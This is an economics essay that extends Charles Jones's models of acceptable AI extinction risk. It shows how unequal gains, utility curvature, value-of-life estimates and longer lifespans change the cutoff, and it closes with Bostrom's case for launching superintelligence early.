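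In the static model, everyone starts with consumption of 1 and utility of 6. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) × u(ĉ) is greater than 6, so the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − 6/u(ĉ)

The one-consumer version puts average consumption in place of ĉ.

### Ten people, one winner

Suppose ten people each consume 1, or about $40,000 a year in Jones's calibration. They have the same utility function and care only about their own consumption. AI permanently raises their total consumption from 10 to 100, and nobody ends up poorer. Jones did not work through this example, but every figure in it follows from Jones's utility formulas.

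If all ten people share the gain equally, each consumes 10. If one person takes the whole gain, that person consumes 91 and the other nine stay at 1, so average consumption is still 10.

| | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **All share:** each person's utility | 8.303 | 6.900 |
| Cutoff | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| **One winner:** the winner's utility | 10.511 | 6.989 |
| Utility of each of the other nine | 6 | 6 |
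| Average utility | 6.451 | 6.099 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Cutoff | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Under log utility, the one-winner society is as good as one in which everyone consumes 1.57, or about $63,000. At γ = 2 the figure is 1.11, or about $44,000. Using average consumption alone would give $400,000 a person in both cases.

The reason for the fall is easier to see in a general formula. Let p be the share of people who gain, and G the rise in each winner's utility. Average utility with AI is 6 + pG, so

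δ* = pG / (6 + pG)

Rearranged, this becomes δ*/(1 − δ*) = p × G/6. The left side is the odds of extinction that the planner will accept (the chance of extinction divided by the chance of survival), and it is proportional to the share of people who gain. For the small risks in question, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so if a tenth as many people gain, each by as much utility as before, the acceptable risk is about a tenth as large.

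At γ = 2, making the winners richer can raise G only a little, because a winner's utility rises by 1 − 1/c, which is always less than 1. A winner who consumes 91 times today's level already has 98.9 percent of the greatest possible gain. Infinite consumption would raise the cutoff only from 1.62 percent to 1.64 percent.

The next table keeps total consumption at ten times today's level and changes only the number of people who share the gain.

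| Who gets the gain | Each winner consumes | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Half | 19 | 19.7% | 7.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 91 | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 901 | 1.1% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,001 | 0.15% | 0.017% |

At γ = 2, going from one winner in ten people to one in a hundred divides the cutoff by almost exactly ten, even though each winner is ten times richer. Under log utility, the extra riches make up for only a small part of the drop in the number of winners. With one winner in ten, each winner's consumption would have to rise ten-billion-fold, to $400 trillion a year, to bring the log cutoff back to 27.7 percent. That is several times what the whole world produces in a year.

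At γ = 2, this planner values a 12.5 percent rise in the consumption of the other nine as much as infinite consumption for the winner. If a tenth of the total gain reached the nine, for example through cheaper goods, their consumption would double. The cutoff would then rise from 1.6 to 8.4 percent at γ = 2, and from 7.0 to 15.1 percent under log utility.

### The gap between two averages

With log utility, the cost of inequality takes a particularly simple form. Write m for average consumption. Average utility is 6 plus the average of log c, which can be split in two:

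average utility = 6 + log m − (log m − average of log c)

The first part, 6 + log m, is the utility of the single average consumer. The bracket is the gap between the log of average consumption and the average of the logs. In the ten-person economy with one winner, log m is 2.30 and the average of the logs is 0.45, so the one-consumer calculation overstates utility per person by 1.85. If people already consume different amounts before AI arrives, there is a gap at the start too, and only the increase in the gap reduces the gain from AI.

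Jones has used this gap to measure welfare before. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, compared living standards across countries by imagining a person who will live the life of a randomly chosen resident. They called this person "Rawls", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they didn't know their place in it. A country's value to this person rises with average consumption, life expectancy and leisure, and falls as the gap widens.

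If consumption is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the gap is half the variance of log consumption. Jones and Klenow put the standard deviation at about 0.54 in the United States and 0.42 in France, which gives gaps of 0.15 and 0.09.

Those gaps are much smaller than the 1.85 in the ten-person economy. To make an inequality index easier to grasp, Creedy suggests imagining a small society with the same index, in which one person is rich and the others are all equal. In a ten-person society of this kind with the American gap of 0.15, the rich member would consume a third of the total, compared with 91 percent for the winner in the one-winner economy.

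Ordinary inequality therefore lowers the cutoff only slightly. If ten equal people became ten times richer on average, but their consumption became as unequal as Americans', the log cutoff would fall from 27.7 percent to 26.4 percent, and the γ = 2 cutoff from 13.0 percent to 12.6 percent. The large falls occur when most people gain nothing.

### The same split in the growth model

Jones's second model adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without AI. Growth with AI is 10 percent a year, and the effective discount rate is 2 percent.

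Now let a tenth of the population receive all the growth above 2 percent a year. The other nine-tenths get the same 2 percent as they would have had anyway, so AI gives them nothing. The tenth remains a tenth, with newborns joining the two groups in the same proportions. Since total consumption grows at 10 percent, each winner's consumption after t years is what remains of the total, shared among a tenth of the people:

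c(t) = 10e^(0.10t) − 9e^(0.02t)

Putting this into the utility function gives an awkward integral, but two simpler consumption paths bracket the answer. For γ = 2, a person's lifetime utility without AI is 325, as before.

- *Lower bound.* A winner's consumption is never below e^(0.10t), the path everyone would follow if all shared the growth, because 9e^(0.10t) is never less than 9e^(0.02t). That path is worth 341.7, so a winner gains at least 16.7.
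- *Upper bound.* No stream can be worth more than life at the utility ceiling, which is 350, so a winner gains at most 25.

The highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 4.9 percent when everyone shares the gains to 0.69 percent when only a tenth of people do. This cutoff is the average gain in utility divided by average utility with AI. When only a tenth of people gain, the average gain is between 1.67 and 2.5, so the cutoff is between 1.67/326.67, or 0.51 percent, and 2.5/327.5, or 0.76 percent. The 0.69 percent figure comes from working out the integral exactly.

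Log utility has no ceiling, so the upper bound needs a different argument. Utility is now 6 + log c, and a stream of consumption growing at rate g is worth 6/0.02 + g/0.02². That is 350 at 2 percent growth and 550 at 10 percent. When everyone shares the gains, the cutoff is therefore 200/550, or 36.4 percent. (Jones's figure of 35 percent is for γ = 1.01.) A winner again gains at least 200. A winner's consumption is always less than 10e^(0.10t), ten times the shared path. Being ten times richer forever adds log 10 to utility every year, which is worth 2.303/0.02, or about 115, so a winner gains at most about 315.

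The average gain is therefore between 20 and 31.5, so the cutoff is between 5.4 percent (20/370) and 8.3 percent (31.5/381.5). The exact cutoff is 7.9 percent.

The fall is even steeper in Jones's first model, where society chooses how long to run the AI at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If one person in ten gets all the growth, a planner with log utility switches the AI off after nine months instead of 40 years. At γ = 2, the running time falls from four and a half years to less than four months.

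The planner still switches the AI on because everyone starts with the same consumption, so the first extra dollar does as much good for the winner as it would for anyone else. But the winner's consumption roughly doubles within a year, and each further dollar is soon worth less than the added risk to the other nine people.

### Distribution compared with curvature

Disagreement about acceptable risk has centred on γ. The table below compares the effect of curvature with the effect of who receives the gains, and adds γ = 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate.

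| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, all share | 27.7% | 18.6% | 13.0% |
| Ten people, one takes the whole gain | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Growth model, all share | 36.4% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Growth model, a tenth take the extra growth | 5.4–8.3% | 1.1–2.0% | 0.5–0.8% |

In the ten-person economy, distribution matters more than γ. Starting from log utility and equal shares, raising γ to 2 roughly halves the cutoff, while giving the whole gain to one person cuts it to a quarter. In the growth model, γ matters more. Raising it divides the cutoff by more than seven, while concentrating the gains divides it by four to seven.

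The order changes because the gains in the growth model are much larger. Growth of 10 percent a year multiplies consumption by 22,000 in a century, and only log utility puts much value on the later part of that rise. If AI brought infinite consumption, the log cutoff would be 100 percent even if only one person in a thousand received it. At γ = 2, distribution matters however large the gain is.

The two effects also compound, together dividing the cutoff by 17 in the ten-person economy and by about 50 in the growth model. Using one average consumer is most misleading when economists assume a high γ.

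These differences are large enough to reverse the decision at risk levels that people take seriously. Growiec and Prettner collect several estimates. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put AI's contribution at about 10 points in 2020. A group of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.38 percent.

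At γ = 2 in the growth model, a 3 percent risk is acceptable if everyone shares the gains but far too high if they go to a tenth of people. With log utility, the same is true of a 10 percent risk. The superforecasters' figure is below every cutoff in the table. All these estimates include the chance that nobody builds such an AI, so the risk from adopting one would be somewhat higher.

### What the example assumes

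Everyone in the example starts out equal. If the winners were already rich, they would have less to gain. At γ = 2, a person who consumes ten times the average has a utility of 6.9, and the maximum is 7, so they can gain at most a tenth as much as someone with average consumption. Unequal starting points can instead raise the cutoff if the gains go to the poor.

A single ĉ exists only if everyone has the same preferences. If people had different values of γ, the planner could still add up their utilities, but no single consumption level would summarize them in the same way for everyone.

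The calculation leaves out altruism, but including it wouldn't change the planner's cutoff if all ten people cared about one another's utility to the same degree, because it would increase the weight on every gain and every death by the same factor. The cutoff would change if people cared mainly about the winner, or mainly about the other nine.

Assuming that nobody gets poorer favours AI, but ordinary households do get poorer in Chen's model. In the ten-person economy at γ = 2, the benefit of infinite consumption for the winner would be cancelled if the other nine each lost 10 percent of their consumption, and the planner would then accept no risk.

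### One number for two judgements

The calculations also use γ to measure both how fast extra consumption loses value to one person and how much the planner minds inequality between people. Economists estimate γ mostly from how individuals save, work and take risks with their own money. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, warn against using estimates of risk aversion to measure aversion to inequality.

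The usual way to find out how much people mind inequality is a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun. One family makes $45,000 a year and four others make $5,000 each. A tax takes $4,000 from the rich family and gives it to the poor ones, but some of the money leaks out through administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept, and he accepted up to 60 percent. That answer implies an ε of about 0.43.

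Other estimates of ε vary widely. According to Gaspar and colleagues, studies that ask people about their attitudes to inequality usually find ε between 0.2 and 2. In a survey of 3,000 Finnish adults, fewer than 30 percent supported a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth if half the money would be lost, which suggests a median ε below 0.5. When the same people chose between imaginary income distributions, most picked the most equal one, and the median ε was 3 or more.

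When the winner consumes 91 and the other nine people consume 1 each, a planner with ε = 2 would take up to $8,281 from the winner to give one of the others a dollar. At ε = 1, the limit is $91, and with Okun's ε it is about $7. Someone who finds $8,281 absurd also has a reason to doubt the 1.6 percent cutoff.

The two numbers can be chosen separately. Growiec and Prettner's general welfare formula combines everyone's consumption using one parameter, then applies a utility function with another. If the sum in the first step is divided by the number of people, that step gives Atkinson's ĉ. In the ten-person economy with one winner and γ = 2 in the utility function, the cutoff depends on ε as follows.

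| Inequality aversion ε | Equally distributed equivalent | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the single average consumer) | 10 | 13.0% |
| 0.43 (Okun) | 4.0 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 5.7% |
| 2 (the same as γ) | 1.11 | 1.6% |

The cutoff approaches zero as ε rises further, because in the limit the planner cares only about the worst-off person, who gains nothing. With an ε as low as Okun's, concentrated gains reduce the acceptable risk only slightly.

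Even a separate ε may not be constant. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, start from hospital triage, where doctors normally give priority to the sickest but in a disaster try to save as many lives as possible. They derive rules under which a society tolerates inequality when it is badly off and minds it more as its welfare rises. Such a society would become more averse to inequality if AI made everyone richer. But if AI left nine people in ten no better or worse off, its overall welfare might hardly rise, and its aversion would then hardly rise either.

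The case for using one number rests on treating the planner's choice as a gamble facing one person. With ε = 0.43, the planner accepts an 11 percent chance of killing ten people to make one of them very rich, even though the other nine have nothing to gain. A person in the position of Jones and Klenow's "Rawls" has an equal chance of being any of the ten. With the AI, that person has a one-in-ten chance of great wealth and a nine-in-ten chance of no change, along with the risk of death.

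Inequality between the ten has become a risk that one individual faces, and estimates of γ are supposed to measure an individual's attitude to risk. If γ is 2, that person will accept at most a 1.6 percent chance of extinction.

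## Can a one-consumer model understate acceptable risk?

Everyone in the ten-person economy starts with the same consumption. Real people are unequal before AI adds anything, and this inequality can raise the acceptable risk. Jones notes in a section on heterogeneity that a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to poor people than to rich people, so the poor should be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

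### Why poorer people should accept a bigger gamble

Under the rule in Jones's first model, a person deciding alone would accept a yearly risk of up to g/v(c). Suppose growth, g, is 10 percent a year and γ = 2. For someone who consumes $20,000 a year, half the average, a life-year is worth v(c) = 2.5 years of consumption, so the highest acceptable risk is 4 percent a year. For someone who consumes $60,000, a life-year is worth 9.5 years of consumption, so the limit is about 1.1 percent. The average consumer's limit is 1.7 percent.

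Jones applies this reasoning to the poorest countries and to low-income Americans. Under log utility, rich and poor nearly agree, and the same two people would accept yearly risks of 1.9 and 1.6 percent.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people who are worse off should want advanced AI sooner. In Chen's model of share prices, households with a larger share of total consumption have a stronger incentive to block AI, because they have more to lose if it displaces their income and can't insure against that loss.

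### Tenfold growth in an unequal society

Suppose half the people consume 0.5 and half consume 1.5, so the average is still 1. AI then multiplies everyone's consumption by ten. Jones did not work through this case, but the figures follow from the utility formulas in Jones's static model.

| | γ = 2 | Log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half: utility without AI, then with it | 5.00, 6.80 | 5.31, 7.61 |
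| Richer half: utility without AI, then with it | 6.33, 6.93 | 6.41, 8.71 |
| Average utility without AI, then with it | 5.67, 6.87 | 5.86, 8.16 |
| **Cutoff for this society** | **17.5%** | **28.2%** |
| Cutoff for one average consumer | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| Cutoff if only the poorer half decided | 26.5% | 30.3% |
| Cutoff if only the richer half decided | 8.7% | 26.4% |

Starting inequality lowers welfare without AI, so society has less to lose. At γ = 2, society also has more to gain. A tenfold rise in consumption then adds 0.9/c to a person's utility, which is 1.8 for the poorer half and 0.6 for the richer half. The average gain is 1.2, a third more than the average consumer's 0.9. Under log utility, everyone gains 2.3, so the cutoff rises only because average utility without AI is 5.86 instead of 6.

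This society is about as unequal as the United States. The log of its average consumption exceeds the average of its members' log consumption by 0.14, compared with 0.15 for Americans in Jones and Klenow's data. If AI raised every American's consumption tenfold, a one-consumer model with γ = 2 would therefore put the cutoff at 13 percent, when it should be about 17 or 18 percent.

An error of that size can reverse a decision. In Jones's first model, the single consumer never switches on an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk. At γ = 2, a planner who adds up the utilities of the two halves would run it for about 16 months.

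### How much the poorer half must receive

Whether the one-consumer cutoff is too low or too high depends on whether the gains reach the people who have least. Raising anyone's consumption by 1 percent raises their utility by 1/v(c) percent, which is more for the poor if v(c) rises with consumption. In that case, the one-consumer cutoff is too low if the equally distributed equivalent grows at least as fast as average consumption. If the gains go mainly to the rich, the equivalent grows more slowly than the average and the cutoff can be too high.

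The next table starts from the same two halves. AI again raises average consumption from 1 to 10, but different people receive the extra.

| Who receives the gain | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff, log utility |
|---|---|---|
| One average consumer | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | 17.5% | 28.2% |
| Everyone, in equal amounts | 17.9% | 29.5% |
| Only the poorer half | 14.7% | 23.6% |
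| Only the richer half | 5.2% | 18.0% |

At γ = 2, the one-consumer figure is right if the poorer half gets 3 percent of the extra consumption, which would slightly more than double what they consume. If they get more, the one-consumer model understates the acceptable risk. Under log utility, the poorer half must get 21 percent for the two models to agree, not far below the 25 percent of consumption they already had. If they get all of the extra consumption, the acceptable risk under log utility falls below the one-consumer figure because the other half gains nothing.

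So a planner with γ = 2 needs only a small share of the gain to go to the poor, while a planner with log utility needs growth to be shared almost in proportion. This is because a small gain to the poor is worth more when the utility function is more curved.

### When the formula makes death an improvement

Much of this effect at γ = 2 comes from how little utility the formula gives to poor people. The formula is implausible for the very poor, because anyone living on less than about $5,700 a year has negative utility, so in the model their deaths would raise total welfare.

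The cutoff can then exceed 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. Someone on $4,000 a year has a utility of −3, so if AI would raise their consumption tenfold, to $40,000, the formula gives a cutoff of 150 percent. Averaging utility across people can hide the problem by bringing the cutoff back below 100 percent. If half the people consume $4,000 and half consume $76,000, average consumption is still $40,000, and a tenfold gain for everyone gives an extinction-risk cutoff of 73 percent at γ = 2. Log utility normally gives a higher cutoff than γ = 2, but here it gives 31 percent.

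The problem affects whole countries. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a similar formula to measure welfare growth in 101 countries. With γ = 2, the value of a life-year in 1960 was negative in 84 of them. Log utility avoided this only when the value of life was high enough. Halving the American figure left 67 countries with negative values in 1960.

Jones and Klenow ran into the same difficulty when they compared living standards. In the *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016), they acknowledge that some of their parameter values gave negative utility to some people in the poorest countries, but reply that a person can have negative utility in some years and still have a life worth living overall. That is a fair defence for someone who passes through a bad year, but consumption never changes in the static model, so anyone with negative utility in one year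 has negative utility over their whole life.

People in very poor places do pay to prevent deaths, though the sums are small by American standards. Jones and Klenow cite a study of how rural Kenyans value clean water, which implies that they would pay between $769 and $3,006 to prevent the death of a child.

### Ways to repair the calibration

With lower curvature, such as log utility with ū = 6, utility stays positive down to about $100 of consumption a year. But log utility has no upper bound, and Jones preferred γ above 1 because it bounds utility.

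Adhami and colleagues tried letting γ, the curvature of utility, rise with consumption. They set it at 2c^0.6, where c is consumption relative to the American average in 2006. This makes γ equal to 2 for the average American and about 0.5 for someone consuming a tenth as much, and no country in their sample has a negative value of life. But they designed the formula to compare countries in the past, and it behaves oddly for an AI boom. At ten times American consumption, γ would be about 8, so extra consumption would soon be worth almost nothing. The formula also makes the rich more cautious. If a life-year is worth 6 to the average American, the highest extinction risk that person would accept for infinite consumption falls from 14.3 percent with a constant γ of 2 to about 9 percent.

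*A different ū for each person.* An economist could choose each person's ū so that a life-year is worth six years of that person's own consumption. At γ = 2, everyone then has the same cutoff for a tenfold gain, 13.0 percent, and so does society as a whole, so existing inequality no longer affects the cutoff. But the person on $20,000 has a utility of 12 and the person on $60,000 a utility of 4, so the poorer person's life counts three times as much in the planner's total. An economist can't use people's choices about risk to decide whether to accept this weighting, because multiplying one person's whole utility scale by three would leave all of that person's choices unchanged.

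A single utility function can fit local values of life if a life-year is worth the same number of years of consumption everywhere. If that number is 6, the function is u(c) = 6c^(1/6), which means γ = 5/6. Utility is always positive, and rich and poor alike accept up to a 32 percent risk of extinction for a tenfold gain in consumption. Adhami and colleagues test versions in which a life-year is worth 4.87, 2.7 and 1 years of consumption. They note that the World Health Organization's old spending thresholds, which valued a year of healthy life at one to three times a country's income per person, also rise in proportion to income.

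The choice between these repairs depends partly on how much more people pay for safety as they get richer, which economists can try to measure.

### What people pay for safety, and what it implies for γ

The *value of a statistical life* is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is $10 million. Economists estimate it from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs, or from surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk.

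Its *income elasticity* is the percentage by which this value rises when income rises by 1 percent. In the AI models, the dollar value of a life-year is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, the top of this fraction rises by 1/v(c) percent and the bottom falls by γ percent. If consumption moves in line with income, then

income elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

For the average American, v(c) is 6, so the elasticity is γ plus about 0.17, which is 2.17 at γ = 2 and 1.17 with log utility. If the elasticity is above 1, v(c) rises with income and poorer people accept bigger risks for the same percentage gain, while below 1 they accept smaller ones.

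Most estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are close to 1. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of a 2025 report, pools 3,870 VSL estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its main models put the elasticity between 1.0 and 1.1, with wide margins of error, and the results across all its models range from 0.5 to 1.5. Results for low- and middle-income countries are higher, from about 1.2 to 2.1, but the OECD warns that splitting the sample by income group gives unstable results.

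Estimates of the elasticity tend to be lower in rich countries. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys from many countries and found an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. The OECD reports that their earlier work on wage data found 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. American regulators typically assume 0.4 to 0.6 when they adjust for growing incomes. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, accept that range for Americans but say that such values "appear nonsensical" for much poorer populations. An elasticity of 0.5 would make a life-year worth 42 years of their own consumption to someone who consumes a fiftieth of the American average.

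Studies that follow one country over time give less consistent answers. American wage data from 1940 to 1980 imply an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0, and matching surveys in China in 2005 and 2016 imply 3. Wage data from Taiwan gave 2 to 5, but only 0.65 to 0.91 after researchers accounted for workers choosing how risky a job to take. Two surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart, gave 0.77. The OECD covers all of these and notes that a rise over time might also reflect growing concern about safety unrelated to income.

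| Estimate | Income elasticity | Implied γ, if v(c) = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Masterman and Viscusi, affluent countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| OECD, main models for all countries | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| American wages, 1940 to 1980 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Needed for γ = 2 | 2.17 | 2 |

In a poor country where a life-year is worth only two years of consumption, an elasticity of 1 would imply a γ of 0.5.

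Taken at face value, the comparisons between countries suggest γ is slightly below 1. Masterman and Viscusi's central estimate for affluent countries is lower still. Growiec and Prettner treat anything from 0.7 to 2 as reasonable, so 0.8 or 0.9 is within the usual range. With γ that low, existing inequality hardly changes the cutoff and can even lower it. At γ = 0.5, the poorer half of the two-group society accepts a 36 percent risk for a tenfold gain and the richer half accepts 45 percent. Society's cutoff is 41.3 percent, slightly below the single consumer's 41.9 percent.

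That would undercut Jones's point about the poor, but also make the general answer much less cautious. At γ = 5/6 the cutoff for a tenfold gain is 32 percent, well over twice the figure at γ = 2. The evidence on the value of life therefore conflicts with the household evidence that supports γ above 1.

Neither kind of study covers the levels of consumption that matter most in the AI models. People's choices about job risks at today's incomes can't show whether utility has a ceiling at 50 or 1,000 times those incomes. The estimates are more informative about the current gap between poor and rich people, and they give little support to a gap as wide as γ = 2 implies.

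### Whose year of life should a global calculation use?

In *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, another chapter of the same report, the OECD recommends a value of a statistical life of $8.5 million for the United States and a population-weighted average of $2.7 million for the world. It advises each country to use its own figure by default. Tanzania's would be about $240,000 if the elasticity is 1, and about $127,000 if it is 1.5. The OECD allows a single shared value for countries that make policy together, such as members of the European Union. It leaves aside proposals to give more weight to losses among poorer people, because economists disagree about how to do so.

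The lowest of these figures are also the least certain. Researchers know much less about what people in lower-income populations would pay to reduce their risk of death than about what people in rich countries would (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*).

The value of life and the consumption level used to calculate an AI cutoff must describe the same person. World average consumption is well below the American level, and the OECD's value of life for the world is about a third of its American value. If both differ by the same factor, a life-year is worth six years of consumption for either population. Combining the American value of life with world average consumption would make a life-year worth about 19 years of consumption. At γ = 2, this would lower the cutoff for a tenfold gain from 13.0 percent to 4.5 percent. Combining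 the world value of life with American consumption would raise it to 32 percent.

The same question arises inside one country. Jones applies the $10 million figure to a person with average consumption, but it could instead describe the median person or the average of what everyone would pay. The OECD puts median household income in the United States at 80 percent of the mean. The next table uses the two-group society as a rough stand-in for America and applies a value of $240,000 per year of life under each of these three interpretations. It assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption tenfold.

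| Who values a life-year at $240,000 | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff, log utility |
|---|---|---|
| A person with average consumption | 17.5% | 28.2% |
| A person with 80 percent of average consumption | 11.4% | 23.3% |
| Everyone's own value, averaged | 22.0% | 28.7% |

If the figure describes someone who consumes less than average, life must be worth more at every income than Jones assumes, and the cutoff falls. If it is an average across everyone, the high values of the rich pull it up, so ordinary lives must be worth less than Jones assumes, and the cutoff rises. At γ = 2, the choice between these two readings changes the cutoff more than existing inequality does.

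Using each person's own value of life seems the most respectful option, but the acceptable risk then depends on how a planner adds those values together. In the two-group society at γ = 2, with Jones's ū of 7 and growth of 10 percent a year for everyone, a planner who adds up utilities initially accepts a yearly risk of up to 2.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the single average consumer and 1.3 percent for a planner who adds up dollar values. The dollar-value planner accepts the least risk because the richer half has 75 percent of the gains but 92 percent of the total dollar value of life.

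## What if the main gain is longer life, and who would get it?

The cutoffs above are for an AI that changes consumption but not death rates. An AI that could speed up invention might also cure cancer and heart disease, and Jones works out a case in which annual mortality falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. With growth of 10 percent, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 percent to 29.0 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

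### Why extra years escape diminishing returns

Jones explains the jump by saying that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Lifetime welfare is roughly the utility of a year multiplied by the number of years, with later years discounted. Without AI, the effective discount rate r in the growth model is 2 percent, so the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years at full value. Halving mortality lowers r to 1.5 percent and raises the total to 66.7 years. An extinction risk of δ takes away a fraction δ of those years, so the planner breaks even when

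(1 − δ) × 66.7 = 50

which gives δ = 25 percent. The utility function doesn't appear in this equation, so high curvature can't shrink the answer. Money works only through the other factor, the utility of a year, which is already 6 out of a possible 7 when γ = 2.

With γ = 2, the exact cutoff for longer life with ordinary 2 percent growth is 25.8 percent. Raising growth to 10 percent adds only three percentage points. Even if AI brought a modest medical gain, cutting mortality by a tenth so that life expectancy rose from 100 years to 111, and did nothing for growth, the cutoff would be 5.2 percent. That is slightly higher than the cutoff for 10 percent growth forever without longer lives.

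The model's birth rate is fixed, so lower mortality also permanently raises population growth. Jones uses a simpler model to check whether the result depends on this. In it, the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. Without discounting, a planner there would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. One person deciding alone would accept the same maximum risk, since an even chance of dying immediately or living twice as long leaves expected years of life unchanged.

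Greater patience lowers the cutoff when AI brings no medical gains, but raises it when AI also lengthens life. With mortality halved and consumption infinite, greater patience raises the γ = 2 cutoff from 30.4 percent to 91.2 percent. At that level of patience, the effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI contains eleven times as many discounted years.

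Jones acknowledges one reason to distrust these high figures. The planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, and many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

### Sharing out the medicine and the money

Jones gives both benefits to everyone, but his formula can also value them separately. At γ = 2, a person's lifetime utility is 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10 percent growth, 438.1 with longer life, and 458.0 with both. If everyone gets the growth but only a tenth of people get the longer lives, average utility is 0.9 × 341.7 + 0.1 × 458.0 = 353.3, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/353.3, or 8.0 percent. If everyone gets the longer life but only a tenth get the growth, the average is 440.1 and the cutoff is 26.2 percent.

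The table extends this to other values of γ. In each case, the people left out keep 2 percent growth, 1 percent mortality, or both. Children belong to the same group as their parents.

| Who gets what | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth for all, no longer lives | 36.4% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Longer lives for all, no extra growth | 28.4% | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| Both for all | 58.6% | 33.7% | 29.0% |
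| Fast growth for all, longer lives for a tenth | 39.6% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Longer lives for all, fast growth for a tenth | 33.3% | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| Both for a tenth, nothing for the rest | 12.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

At γ = 2, the result depends far more on who gets the medicine than on who gets the money. In the table, the lucky tenth's consumption grows at 10 percent a year. If the whole economy grew at that rate and they took all the extra growth, they would be much richer, but the 26.2 percent figure would rise to at most 26.3 percent.

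With log utility the order reverses, because a planner who puts no ceiling on the value of consumption loses more when nine people in ten miss the growth than when they miss the medicine. The two splits give equal cutoffs when γ is between 1.07 and 1.08. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate of 1.5, or at Jones's preferred values, who gets the medicine matters more than who gets the growth.

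Longer life for a few people can also justify more risk than extra consumption for a few. At γ = 2, no amount of extra consumption for a tenth of people can raise the cutoff above 0.8 percent. If AI gave that tenth fast growth and also ended death among them, leaving everyone else as they were, the cutoff would be about 10 percent. At that cutoff, the other 90 percent of people would face about a 10 percent risk of death for no benefit.

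It also matters who gets the extra years, but in a different way from who gets extra money. In the society where half the people consume $20,000 a year and half $60,000, an extra dollar at γ = 2 does nine times as much good for someone in the poorer half. But an extra year of life adds 5 units of utility for the poorer person and 6.33 for the richer one, so a planner who adds up utilities would give medicine to the rich even while giving money to the poor. Few people would defend giving the medicine to the rich, and that result follows from the same feature of the formula that gives the very poor negative utility.

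### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The most prominent recent argument from longevity makes no use of consumption at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligent AI now with never launching it, and counts only the interests of people already alive. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

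(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. If AI added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit applies when a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent, the 40 years are worth 18 years and the 1,400 are worth 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent. Bostrom also allows for the possibility that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects many, using a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. With both adjustments, the limit falls to about 35 percent.

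Bostrom's fuller models allow a delay while researchers make the AI safer. One version includes discounting, a curved utility function and a doubling in the quality of life, and assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20 percent, and 8.4 years if it is 50 percent. Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly to build the system and then pause briefly before deploying it.

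He also argues that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old and the sick may die during a delay, and the poor and miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, so they should all prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. In the go/no-go calculation with 3 percent discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 76 percent, and someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 34 percent.

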